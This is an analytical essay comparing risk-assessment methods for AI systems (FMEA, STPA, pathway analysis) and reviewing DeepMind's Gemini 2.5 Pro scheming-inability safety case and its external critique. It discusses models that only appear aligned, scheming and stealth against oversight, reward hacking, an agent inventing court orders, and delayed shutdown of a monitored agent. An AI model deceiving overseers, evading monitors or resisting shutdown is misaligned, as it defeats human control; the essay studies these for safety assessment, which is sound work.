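- **Model:** it gives a wrong answer, or a right one with the wrong degree of confidence.
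- **Prompt:** the developer's standing instructions to the model are ambiguous or out of date.
- **Tools:** a program that the model calls times out, or its supplier changes how it works.
- **Data:** the training data leave out a group of people, or a document that the model looks up is wrong.
- **Memory:** the system reuses a stored note that is no longer true.
- **Filters:** they block too little, block too much, or work for only some users.
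- **Settings:** somebody enters a threshold in the wrong unit.
- **Access rights:** the system can change live records when its task requires only reading them.
- **Human reviewers:** they lack the time, information or authority to correct a mistake.

The last item needs more detail than it usually gets. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists nine roles that a person overseeing an AI system might have, including correcting errors, bearing accountability and slowing the process down. A reviewer whose role is to bear accountability may be unable to correct errors. If an inventory says only "human review", the analyst can't tell what a failure of that review would be.

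Some components that look separate should share an entry. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so three such agents checking each other's work provide less protection than three independent checks. They also note that a coordinator can become a single point of failure when several agents report to it.

The inventory also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want engineers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. Engineers must also update the FMEA after each change, since a new tool needs its own row and a new model may fail in ways the old one did not.

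### What analysts have found in machine-learning systems

The text-to-image study is the most detailed of these applications. Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then carried out three analyses, finding 22 failure modes in the preparation of training data, 14 in the connection of the model to its filters, and 11 in an artist's use of the finished product. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours on each analysis and needed no detailed information about the model.

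Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications, although FMEA has no step for considering ethics. In one that seemed new to public discussion, a filter that removes non-English text might also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. Marginalized groups often introduce new words, so this fault alone, without any attacker, could leave artists from those groups with a tool that handles their vocabulary badly.

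The analysis of the finished product's filters identified a partial failure much like the one in the prescription table. A filter for inappropriate prompts might work for English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters. This failure scored 294, above the 245 for a filter that rejects harmless prompts.

Rismani and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that the lists are not exhaustive. They did the analysis themselves, without the product's engineers, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They compared the results with published work but did not measure how often the failures happen in a real product. The study is good evidence that the method can suggest pathways other people have missed, but it tells us little about how many the method leaves out.

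Other applications are less detailed. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* reports that a machine-learning system fits easily into an FMEA, but lists only three causes of a faulty prediction: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. "Unstable model" could cover many failures with different remedies, as "pipe break" does in a reactor study. Pan and colleagues give more detail, listing 12 failure modes that range from tool failures to information lost as agents pass work to one another. They give typical causes, warning signs and controls for each, but no risk priority number.

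Analysts can also use FMEA to identify very large harms. Touzet and colleagues apply it to the training process that is supposed to give a model acceptable goals. The failure mode is a model that only appears to have such goals, and the cause is training that rewards outputs which mislead human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low. But an analyst has to think of this failure mode when they reach the row for the training process.

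Developers of general-purpose models have trouble filling in the severity column, because severity depends on where customers use the model. In *Pattern-based AI Risk Assessment*, Ikhsan, Kiesling and colleagues list a system's components, attach known risks to each and then add the details of a particular use. In their example, a language model sorts terms into categories. If it puts the lunate, a wrist bone, under the forearm, a clinic could give a patient the wrong treatment. The same kind of mistake in an online shop leads to poor recommendations and lost sales. A developer can list the mistake but may have to leave its severity blank until it knows who the customer is.

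Practitioners had similar doubts. For a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage social and ethical risks at six companies. The interviewees liked the structure of FMEA but were unsure they could identify every failure mode, and some thought it would be hard to divide a model into functions. They also questioned how the method would work for systems with no defined use. These were first impressions, since the interviewees were only imagining using FMEA on their systems, but the text-to-image study later had the same difficulty with the model's internal structure.

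### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf's more basic objection is that FMEA is suited to hardware. Hardware parts break at random, through wear or radiation for example, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that treating such failures as random is technically infeasible and does not help anyone find the design problem behind them. The problem is worse for AI models because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

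The English-only filter misses every allergy note in Portuguese, so its failures are not random. If 1% of a clinic's notes are in Portuguese, it misses the allergies in that 1%. If the clinic opens a branch where the figure is 30%, it misses those too, although the filter has not changed. An occurrence rating therefore depends on the clinic as much as on the filter, and becomes wrong when the patients change. A second copy of the filter would not help because it would miss the same notes, whereas a second relay of the same kind can protect against a random break in the first.

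Khlaaf also objects that FMEA covers component defects and misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Khlaaf would use it only for hardware components, within a broader assessment. Koessler and Schuett likewise left hardware reliability techniques out of their review of methods for AI companies, although they thought these might become more relevant.

The objection is convincing against the occurrence ratings, and so against the risk priority numbers that depend on them, but it applies much less to the listing of failures. An analyst can find a systematic design fault such as "works only in English" by asking how a filter might work partially, without knowing any failure rate. Rismani and colleagues found theirs this way. Pan and colleagues similarly use incident reports to list causes but decline to calculate rates, because the reports do not record how much people used the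 systems.

Khlaaf's method retains something close to the listing step. Assessors go through categories that include data, the model, software infrastructure, interfaces and human roles, and consider each one "even if they are not perceived as risks". The method also leaves the estimation of likelihood to future work. The resemblance is limited, since Khlaaf adds categories that are not components, such as the field of use and the characteristics of the people affected, and wants assessors to examine how the categories interact. But Khlaaf and the users of FMEA largely agree that assessors should go through the parts before deciding which ones matter.

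A complete inventory would still miss some pathways, such as the fraudster's persuasive message, because no part of the system has to fail.

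## Starting from the whole system and its interactions

An analyst working backwards from a catastrophe would probably miss the fraudster's message as well, because one fraud is too small to be a top event. A third approach is to start from the whole system, including its users and the organization that runs it, and study how its parts affect one another.

### Harm without a broken part

The main argument for this approach is that a system can be unsafe even if every part meets its specification. Suppose the operators of the prescription system replace the English-only allergy filter, which harmed 125 patients a year. The new filter recognizes every allergy, as specified, but also raises many false alarms. Looking into each alarm leaves the pharmacist less time to check doses, so the pharmacist now misses one wrong dose in 25 instead of one in 50. The new filter prevents 125 allergic reactions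 a year, but 400 of the model's wrong doses reach patients instead of 200, so overall 75 more patients are harmed each year.

An analyst who studied only the filter would call the change an improvement. The extra harm comes from the link between the filter and the pharmacist's workload, and that link has no obvious place in a list of parts or a list of catastrophes.

Harm can also build up from effects that are too small to notice one at a time. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose diagnoses are biased against some patients. The small harms add up as the system diagnoses more people. If other hospitals adopt similar models, the same group fares worse at all of them. Medical practice then adapts to the systems, and the bias becomes a public health problem.

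### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

The best-known method for this kind of search is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail, defense and the car industry. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces it to a model of accidents that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Leveson treated safety as an emergent property, one that results from the interactions of people, technology and their surroundings rather than from any single part. She and John Thomas later turned the model into STPA and wrote its standard handbook.

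Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, divides the method into four stages:

1. **Define the losses.** The analyst lists outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as injury to a patient. The next task is to list the states of the system that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. The handbook calls these states hazards, which is a narrower sense than a potential source of harm, so "dangerous state" is clearer here. One dangerous state is that a patient is about to receive a dose that does not suit their current condition. Reversing it gives a safety constraint: the system must not dispense such a dose.
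2. **Draw the control structure.** A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions. It issues control actions, which are commands, and receives feedback about their effects. For example, the pharmacist controls dispensing by approving or rejecting prescriptions, and a manager controls how many prescriptions the pharmacist must check per hour. Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls.
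3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could lead to a dangerous state.
4. **Build loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might issue an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. Typical reasons are a broken part, missing feedback or a process model that no longer matches reality.

For the pharmacist's approval, the four kinds of unsafe control action might look like this:

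- **The controller does not give the command.** The pharmacist leaves an urgent and correct prescription unapproved.
- **The controller gives the command and it causes harm.** The pharmacist approves a wrong dose.
- **The controller gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The pharmacist approves a dose before the latest blood test arrives.
- **The command lasts too long or ends too soon.** An approval for repeat prescriptions stays valid for a year, although the patient's condition changes after two months.

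The question about timing leads to a pathway missing from the earlier lists. At 8 a.m. the model prepares a prescription from the patient's most recent kidney test. At 9 a.m. the pharmacist checks the dose against the same test and correctly approves it. At 11 a.m. the laboratory reports, within its agreed time, that the patient's kidney function has worsened. At 2 p.m. the pharmacy dispenses the approved dose, which is now too high.

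If a new result arrives between approval and dispensing for one prescription in 200, and one in 100 of those results calls for a different dose, 500 patients a year receive a wrong dose even though no part of the system has failed. These cases are in addition to the 1,200 harmful errors from the model and the shared database.

In the loss scenario, the pharmacist still believes that the approved dose suits the patient, because nobody sends pharmacists new test results after they approve a prescription. The operators need software that withdraws an approval when a relevant result comes in, since neither a more accurate model nor a more careful pharmacist would help.

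An analyst using failure mode analysis might also have found this by asking what happens if an approval comes too early. But they would have had to connect the approval with the laboratory, and they would have had little reason to think about the laboratory because it does its job properly.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Mylius applied the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. Automated monitors and a human auditor check the agent's work. The setting comes from a published sketch of a safety case, and the analysis covers only a small part of it. Mylius listed six losses and analyzed one, the loss of intellectual property. Mylius then chose one of 18 dangerous states and developed loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions, selected to illustrate a range of causes.

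The causes varied. In one scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory has no effect because of a software bug, and nothing in the system confirms whether the command worked. This is a single-component failure that the designers could have caught with one extra check. In another scenario, the monitoring works and a team notices a problem, but the team delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish urgent research and the security staff lack the authority to insist. An analyst who left managers and deadlines out of the diagram would have no reason to consider this delay.

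This is good evidence that STPA can suggest several kinds of causes, but weak evidence that it finds more than other methods. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. The safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that an analyst could add to it.

An analyst who starts from the whole system still has to decide at the outset which outcomes count, much like one who starts from a catastrophe. All six of Mylius's losses are losses to the AI company, such as lost productivity, reputation or money. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses, such as damage to national security. Mylius took the dangerous states from a threat model that somebody was assumed to have already prepared. The advantage over starting from a catastrophe is that the losses can be much broader and the search for causes goes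 through every command in the system.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used broader losses in their study of three real systems. One is a warning system in the Netherlands that uses linear regression to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Another is a program under development in Canada that learns how much insulin a diabetic patient needs and adjusts the dose without human approval. The third is the use of text-to-image models to draw storyboards for videos. The 14 losses they identified range from a baby's death to a patient's loss of privacy and an artist's loss of creativity.

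For each system they drew three control diagrams, covering different stages of development and use. The lead author did the analyses, then checked the results against published work and with experts. Access to the developers varied widely. The insulin study involved monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, while the sepsis study relied mainly on one preliminary meeting and a published paper.

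The sepsis system shows most clearly what a study of the parts can miss. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstands an alert or trusts it too much and orders a blood test at the wrong time. The doctor's role also depends on hospital policy. The model advises doctors if they may ignore its alerts, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on every alert, so the same software needs a different diagram under each policy.

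Rismani and colleagues found two other recurring causes that would be easy to leave off an inventory of parts. Model developers often use data that another team collected at a different time, with no way to report problems back to that team. And a model can change through retraining, or people can find new uses for it, faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

Rismani and colleagues also describe limitations of STPA. It represents every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a pharmacist approving a prescription better than two coworkers making a decision together. The results also depend on the analyst, who may leave out social factors. They suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists.

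The work takes time, though perhaps less than its critics fear. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, analyzing the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgment was made in hindsight and concerns an ordinary software service.

### From aspects of a system to effects on society

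A control diagram is hard to draw when nobody knows what people will use the system for. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with text-to-image models. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, so they restricted the last diagram to producing and publishing a particular storyboard. A developer of a general-purpose model would need a great many such diagrams.

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this by starting from what they call aspects of the AI system, which fall into four categories:

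- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, which are the inputs, tools and access that let the system act, such as a connection to the internet
- impact domains, which are the parts of life where harm occurs, such as people's health or a country's infrastructure

An assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for this system while holding the others constant, and asks which harms become possible. For example, a model that drafts emails could do little damage to a company's accounts by drafting badly, but it could do a lot if it had permission to approve payments. The assessor also considers harms from the system's skill and from its errors, as Chin does, and from combinations of the two. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that plans well but understands side effects poorly, and so competently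 carries out an unsafe plan.

The assessor then traces a pathway from the aspect to its effects on society, step by step. Wisakanto and colleagues list ways harm can spread or grow between steps. One is accrual, in which small harms add up, and another is correlation, in which many organizations suffer the same problem because they use similar systems. The assessor can also start with a harm in one of the impact domains and work backwards. If a pathway turns up in only one direction, the search in the other direction may have a gap.

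To estimate a pathway's probability, the assessor multiplies the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. For a simple case of misuse:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 1 in 2, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. In practice, assessors choose from nine broad bands of likelihood and six of severity, because nobody can estimate either more precisely.

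Wisakanto and colleagues give up depth for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a reasonable choice for building a scenario set, since an assessor can refine a rough estimate later only if the pathway is in the set.

However, their scoring can understate small harms that add up. The report card gives the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group and does not add the scenarios together. If 50 scenarios in a group each cause two deaths a year on average, the report card shows the level for two deaths, although the total is 100. A separate table lists the number of scenarios, but a busy manager may look only at the report card. The analysis of interactions and of how harm spreads is also optional, so an organization that picks the simplest version will skip it. The accompanying workbook was still an early test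 version in 2025, and Wisakanto and colleagues left the question of how well assessors cover the hazards to later studies.

Touzet and colleagues, in their December 2025 paper for SaferAI, emphasize that analysts should build scenarios and estimate probabilities together. Without scenarios, the picture of risk is incomplete, and analysts need the estimates to compare risks. They also observe that published AI scenarios tend to focus on one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually omit part of the chain from hazard to harm. When separate teams model separate kinds of risk, there may be no team responsible for a pathway that crosses from one kind to another.

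### When separate risks combine

Such a gap is likely between misuse and misalignment, because developers usually model the two threats separately. An analyst studying misuse can easily assume that the model does only what the user requests, and one studying misalignment can easily assume that the user is honest. Neither assumption holds if a bad request makes the model more likely to behave badly.

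Suppose a debt collection company uses an AI agent that its developer trained to recover as much money as possible. One employee in 100 tells the agent to get the money by any means. In ordinary conversations, the agent invents a court order one time in 10,000, which nobody wants it to do. If the two events were independent, both would occur in one conversation in a million. But if the instruction raises the chance of an invented court order to 1 in 20, both occur in one conversation in 2,000, or 500 times as often. An assessor who measured the two rates separately and multiplied them would miss nearly all of this risk.

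Touzet and colleagues recommend methods that represent such dependence, including Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. The diagram helps only if someone thinks to draw the arrow from the employee's instruction to the agent's behavior and has some evidence of how strong the effect is.

Several AI agents can also cause harm together even when each behaves sensibly. Suppose 40 hospitals each have an agent that orders medicines and normally keeps ten days' supply of a certain drug. If the supplier's stock runs low, each agent orders enough to double its hospital's reserve to 20 days. This is prudent for one hospital, but when all 40 agents do it at once, they order an extra 400 days' worth of one hospital's use from a supplier that has only 200. The last hospitals to order do not get even their normal delivery, while others hold twice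 what they need. Even a thorough test of a single agent would not reveal the problem. Wisakanto and colleagues include harmful coordination and unforeseen competition between AI systems among the hazards that a single agent would not produce.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument about the largest harms. In what she calls the decisive type, an abrupt event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence destroys humanity or permanently cripples civilization. In the accumulative type, smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a shock that a healthier society might have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

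If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about existential catastrophe has reason to list moderate harms. A team working backwards from a takeover would miss them, for the same reason that the blackout tree left out the wrongly disconnected households. To include them, the team would need to add "collapse after years of institutional decline" as another top event.

An analyst can connect almost any harm to the decline of institutions, so the argument alone does not show which harms belong on the list. It is also a hypothesis about events with no close precedent, so nobody can estimate the probability of collapse from past cases. An analyst should at least be able to name a mechanism by which a harm would contribute to the decline. The biased diagnoses have one, because errors would add up instead of canceling out if many hospitals used similar models. There is no obvious mechanism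 for a chatbot that gives one customer the wrong refund deadline.

### Too many combinations to check

The practical objection to studying interactions is their number. A system with 20 components has 20 possible single failures, 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). At ten minutes each, an analyst would need less than three and a half hours for the single failures, about 32 hours for the pairs and 190 hours for the triples. Groups of four would add 4,845 combinations.

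STPA analysts avoid part of this growth by examining commands, or control actions, instead of combinations of components. Mylius lists at least 24 control actions, and asking four questions about each makes 96 questions, whereas 24 components would form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. But whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances, so analysts face the combinations again when they choose which circumstances to consider.

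Analysts therefore need rules for discarding combinations. Each rule saves work but can also discard a real harm pathway, as these examples for a 20-component system show.

| Rule | Saving | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what could cause a priority loss | Depends on the loss | Other harms, such as a breach of privacy when the priority is patients' deaths |
| Combine only parts that the diagram connects | With 30 connections, 30 pairs remain out of 190 | Parts that affect each other through something outside the diagram, as the hospitals' agents do through their supplier |
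| Merge the parts into groups | Five groups form 10 pairs and 10 triples | Interactions between two parts in the same group |
| Stop at pairs | All 1,140 triples disappear | Harms that need three conditions |
| Drop combinations below a set probability | Depends on the cut-off | Failures with a common cause |

Mylius recommends the first rule for teams with limited time. These teams still draw the whole control structure but develop only the unsafe control actions that could lead to the chosen loss. They can use the same diagram to study other losses later, so the omission is easy to repair. Merging is harder to undo, because an analyst who has grouped the allergy filter and the pharmacist as "checks" may never notice that one overloads the other.

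Wisakanto and colleagues use a version of the fourth rule. Assessors who choose the fuller analysis go through pairs of aspects in a matrix. For combinations of three or more, they rely on known threats and any others they can think of. In one of the paper's examples, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access together allow an attack that no two of them would. Experts already worry about that combination, so assessors would probably include it, but they might miss an unfamiliar one.

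Examining only the triples that contain a pair already known to be harmful would miss every minimal cut set of three, because no two members of such a set are enough to cause the harm. The earlier regional blackout required the wrong command, the missing limiter and the misread alarm together. An analyst following this rule would find all three pairs harmless and never examine the triple. A better rule is to keep any pair that leaves only one protection in place, and then ask what could disable that protection.

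The probability cut-off is also risky, because analysts often calculate the probability as if the failures were independent. In the prescription system, that calculation gives 1 in 50,000 for a model error that the pharmacist misses, so a cut-off of 1 in 20,000 would exclude this combination. The shared database raises the true probability to about 1 in 8,300, well above the cut-off.

The remedy takes fairly little work. Before multiplying anything, the analyst can list whatever several parts share, such as a database, a supplier, an underlying model or an overworked pharmacist, and ask what would happen to those parts if it went wrong. A system with six shared dependencies needs six questions, and the analyst would have caught the outdated database by asking one of them.

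## Whether severe harm needs several things to go wrong at once

An assessor could skip most of these combinations if severe harm always required the same few conditions. As in the blackout tree, one negative test would then rule out every path. With two required abilities, A and B, this inability argument has three lines:

- Severe harm requires A and B.
- The model lacks A, or it lacks B.
- Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

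The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute is about whether the premises are true. The first premise is much harder to establish because it covers every pathway, including those nobody has written down. In fault-tree terms, every minimal cut set must contain both A and B. A single pathway that needs neither A nor B defeats the argument, however good the tests are.

As an invented example, suppose testers are 95% sure that a model lacks ability A and, independently, 95% sure that it lacks ability B. The chance that it has both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so even if a model with both were certain to cause severe harm, the risk would be no higher than that. If a pathway that needs neither ability adds a 1% chance of severe harm, the total rises to about 1.25%, and better tests for A and B could not bring it below 1%.

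The 0.25% figure also depends on the two tests being wrong for separate reasons. If one flaw in the testing method hides both abilities, the chance that the model has both could be as high as 5%.

### Google DeepMind's argument from two abilities

The most explicit argument of this kind is a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. They therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

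Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the two branches of the argument. The first is the premise that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth means the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled people, and situational awareness means a basic understanding of its own circumstances. The second is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on its results in a set of test tasks.

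DeepMind based the requirement for stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for. If a company oversees its AI models about as closely as its staff, a model would need to be as good at escaping notice as the most skilled people to do the same.

Barrett and five others each spent about a day a week on their review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the optimism of people assessing their own product. They also praised the safety case for being more open about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for releasing a model.

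Their most basic criticism is about the support for the first branch. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus and two works, one of which also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

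This criticism would hold even if nobody had found a counterexample. A claim about all pathways must be based on a search of those pathways. A comparison with employees can help assessors decide where to look, but it cannot replace the search.

### Pathways that need neither ability

Barrett and colleagues then did their own search, starting with a group brainstorm. Two of the four pathways they developed can occur without the model trying to deceive anyone.

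In one pathway, an employee creates the danger by giving a model too much access or checking its work too lightly. For example, an engineer uses a coding agent on systems close to live service. The agent changes software and settings, such as traffic limits. The changes pass the automated checks, and a colleague approves them without noticing that they make an outage more likely. An ordinary variation in traffic then sets off a series of failures, and payment companies, airlines and hospitals that rely on Google Cloud lose service.

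The other pathway is gradual. Staff give a model more work because it has done well, and they check less of that work. Eventually they no longer understand their own software well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. This can happen even if the model is fully aligned.

Both pathways are hypothetical, and the reviewers' view that they are plausible without further protections is a judgment. But an assessor can tell, without estimating their probability, that the first premise omits them.

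The outage still requires five conditions at once: the agent's access, a harmful change, checks that miss it, a colleague who approves it and a variation in traffic. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that severe harm needs these two abilities, but not to the broader idea that severe harm needs several conditions. All five are ordinary, and a test of the model's stealth would not reveal any of them.

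The reviewers also questioned whether a model must have the two abilities itself. Somebody may give it information or access that, according to the safety case, it would have to obtain on its own. A model can also have an ability only in part, but DeepMind treated each ability as either present or absent. The reviewers therefore recommend showing that a model lacks both abilities, not just one.

This would improve the argument, because the developer would no longer have to claim that every pathway needs both abilities, only that every pathway needs at least one. But the outage needs neither, so it would defeat the revised argument too.

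### What CrowdStrike and Knight Capital show

The reviewers also looked for real cases. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

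Neither disaster required anyone to hide anything. The reviewers conclude that DeepMind has not shown that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, because a single change that passes ordinary checks can do severe harm if it reaches a sensitive enough system.

Taken literally, the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" is false if CrowdStrike's staff worked under ordinary oversight, as the reviewers assume. Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample because it lost less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe financial damage, which was a loss of more than $1 billion in a single incident. The reviewers set their own threshold because DeepMind did not define severe harm.

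DeepMind probably meant the narrower claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot deliberately cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Neither case tests this directly, because nobody at either company intended the damage. Companies release many updates and very few end in disaster, so someone who wanted to cause a particular harm could not count on the kind of rare lapse that is enough for an accident.

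The two cases are still some evidence of how strong oversight is. If checks can miss a change that crashes millions of computers when nobody is trying to hide it, getting a harmful change past them may not require exceptional skill.

The reviewers briefly mention a third case that is closer to DeepMind's subject. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced losses of several billion euros on positions that one of its traders had built without permission and concealed. Concealment mattered, which supports DeepMind's view that a person needs some stealth. But the required level of stealth is lower than DeepMind assumed, unless this trader was among the world's most skilled people at hiding things.

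DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader still, because a misaligned model can also make honest mistakes. The reviewers understand that DeepMind chose this wording intentionally, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims). On that reading, an accident that gets past oversight counts against the safety case. But elsewhere DeepMind repeatedly limits its argument to harm through scheming, which would make such accidents mostly irrelevant.

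The cases therefore refute DeepMind's wording and weaken its assumption about oversight. They do not show that a scheming model could do severe harm without exceptional stealth, but the safety case does not rule this out.

### What DeepMind can say in reply

DeepMind clarified the intended headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues report no response to their objections. The closest thing to a reply is in the safety case itself, where DeepMind acknowledges that AI models may act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm and work under weaker oversight. DeepMind still expects its argument to hold for the near future, and extends it only to immediate successors within four months.

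DeepMind could also reply that mistakes belong in a different assessment, since another DeepMind paper from 2025 lists them as a separate category of risk. This would be a good answer if some other assessment covered them. But the reviewers point out that DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, but not mistakes. An accident like CrowdStrike's could then fall outside both documents.

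The omission matters less if the safety case was only research, since a research paper can reasonably study a single pathway. A company deciding on a release needs to know about all of them. The company cites the safety case in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used it to decide on the release.

### One failure or several?

The CrowdStrike outage also shows how hard it can be to count failures. An update was faulty, and controls did not stop it. If those controls normally catch such faults and happened to miss this one, two things failed. But if they could never have detected this type of fault, the faulty update was enough on its own to cause the outage.

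The English-only allergy filter has the same ambiguity. On a diagram, a harmful prescription for a patient with an allergy note in Portuguese has to get past the model, the filter and the pharmacist. In practice the filter misses all such notes, so only the model and the pharmacist can prevent the harm. An assessor who counts the boxes on the diagram would overestimate how many things must go wrong.

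The claim that severe harm needs several failures at once is hard to judge without knowing what each control can detect. It is most credible when someone has deliberately introduced typical faults and checked that each control catches them on its own.

### When a model supplies only the hardest step

Even where several conditions are all necessary, a model does not have to supply all of them. Suppose a criminal plans a fraud in five steps. Four of them each succeed 80% of the time. The fifth is a convincing letter in a language the criminal barely knows, and it succeeds only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is:

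0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

If a language model raises the letter's chance of success to 50%, the whole plan's chance rises to about 20%. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| Help from the model | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One of the four easier steps becomes certain | 2.6% |
| All four easier steps become certain | 5% |
| The hardest step rises from 5% to 50% | 20% |

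Partial help with the hardest step is worth far more to a criminal than perfect help with everything else. A tester who asked the model to carry out the whole fraud by itself might see it fail every time and correctly conclude that it lacked the necessary abilities. But the tester would learn little about the risk, because the criminal already has the other four abilities.

If the model cannot help with the hardest step, such as getting a bank employee to release the money in person, then its help with the other steps cannot raise the overall chance of success above 5%. A developer could reasonably give that pathway a low priority, provided it had good evidence about which step was hardest and checked again when the model changed.

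### Faster research without full automation

The same issue arises when the danger is the speed of research. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, mainly because its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work. In May METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, published its objection that this argument leaves out the possibility that models speed up research without fully automating it. For example, models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still choose the direction of the research.

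Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 deciding what to study and 90 carrying it out. If a model does the 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is more than five times as fast, although people still make every decision about its direction.

The gain would be much smaller if something else slowed the work. If 60 of the 90 days go to waiting for experiments to run on scarce computer chips, speeding up the other 30 days tenfold leaves 73 days, and the project is only 1.4 times as fast. So even if full automation is ruled out, the gain could be anywhere from modest to very large, and the large gain would exceed the doubling in pace that Anthropic uses as its threshold.

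METR rated the claims in Anthropic's argument separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to show that the risk was low. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use, during which no credible report emerged of the model substantially automating any field of research relevant to the risk.

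Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and METR learned that one of them never directly answered the question.

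SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, notes on its blog that the same 16 people reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%. METR doubts, based on its trials with software developers, that people can judge such effects accurately, so neither set of answers deserves much weight. But only the reported gains bear on acceleration, and an assessor who asked just about replacing a researcher would not have collected them.

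METR's agreement applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Axios reports that by August, Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to carry out automated research and development.

### A trial of partial help in biology

Experiments that measure partial help are rare. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026, a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks and some of the novices had help from mid-2025 AI models. The researchers found no significant difference in how many people completed the full sequence of tasks. They estimated that people with AI help were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task, but the range of plausible values included no effect.

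A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect on the full sequence. Suppose one person in 20 completes the sequence without help. A group of 76 would then have about four successes. If AI help doubled the rate, the other group would have about eight, and chance alone often creates a gap that large.

A very large effect would have been easier to detect. If a 1.4-fold gain applied equally to each of five independent tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The group with AI help would have had about 20 successes instead of four. The result for the full sequence is therefore evidence against multiplying the estimated gain across tasks. The true gain may be smaller than 1.4-fold, or the model may help least with the hardest task.

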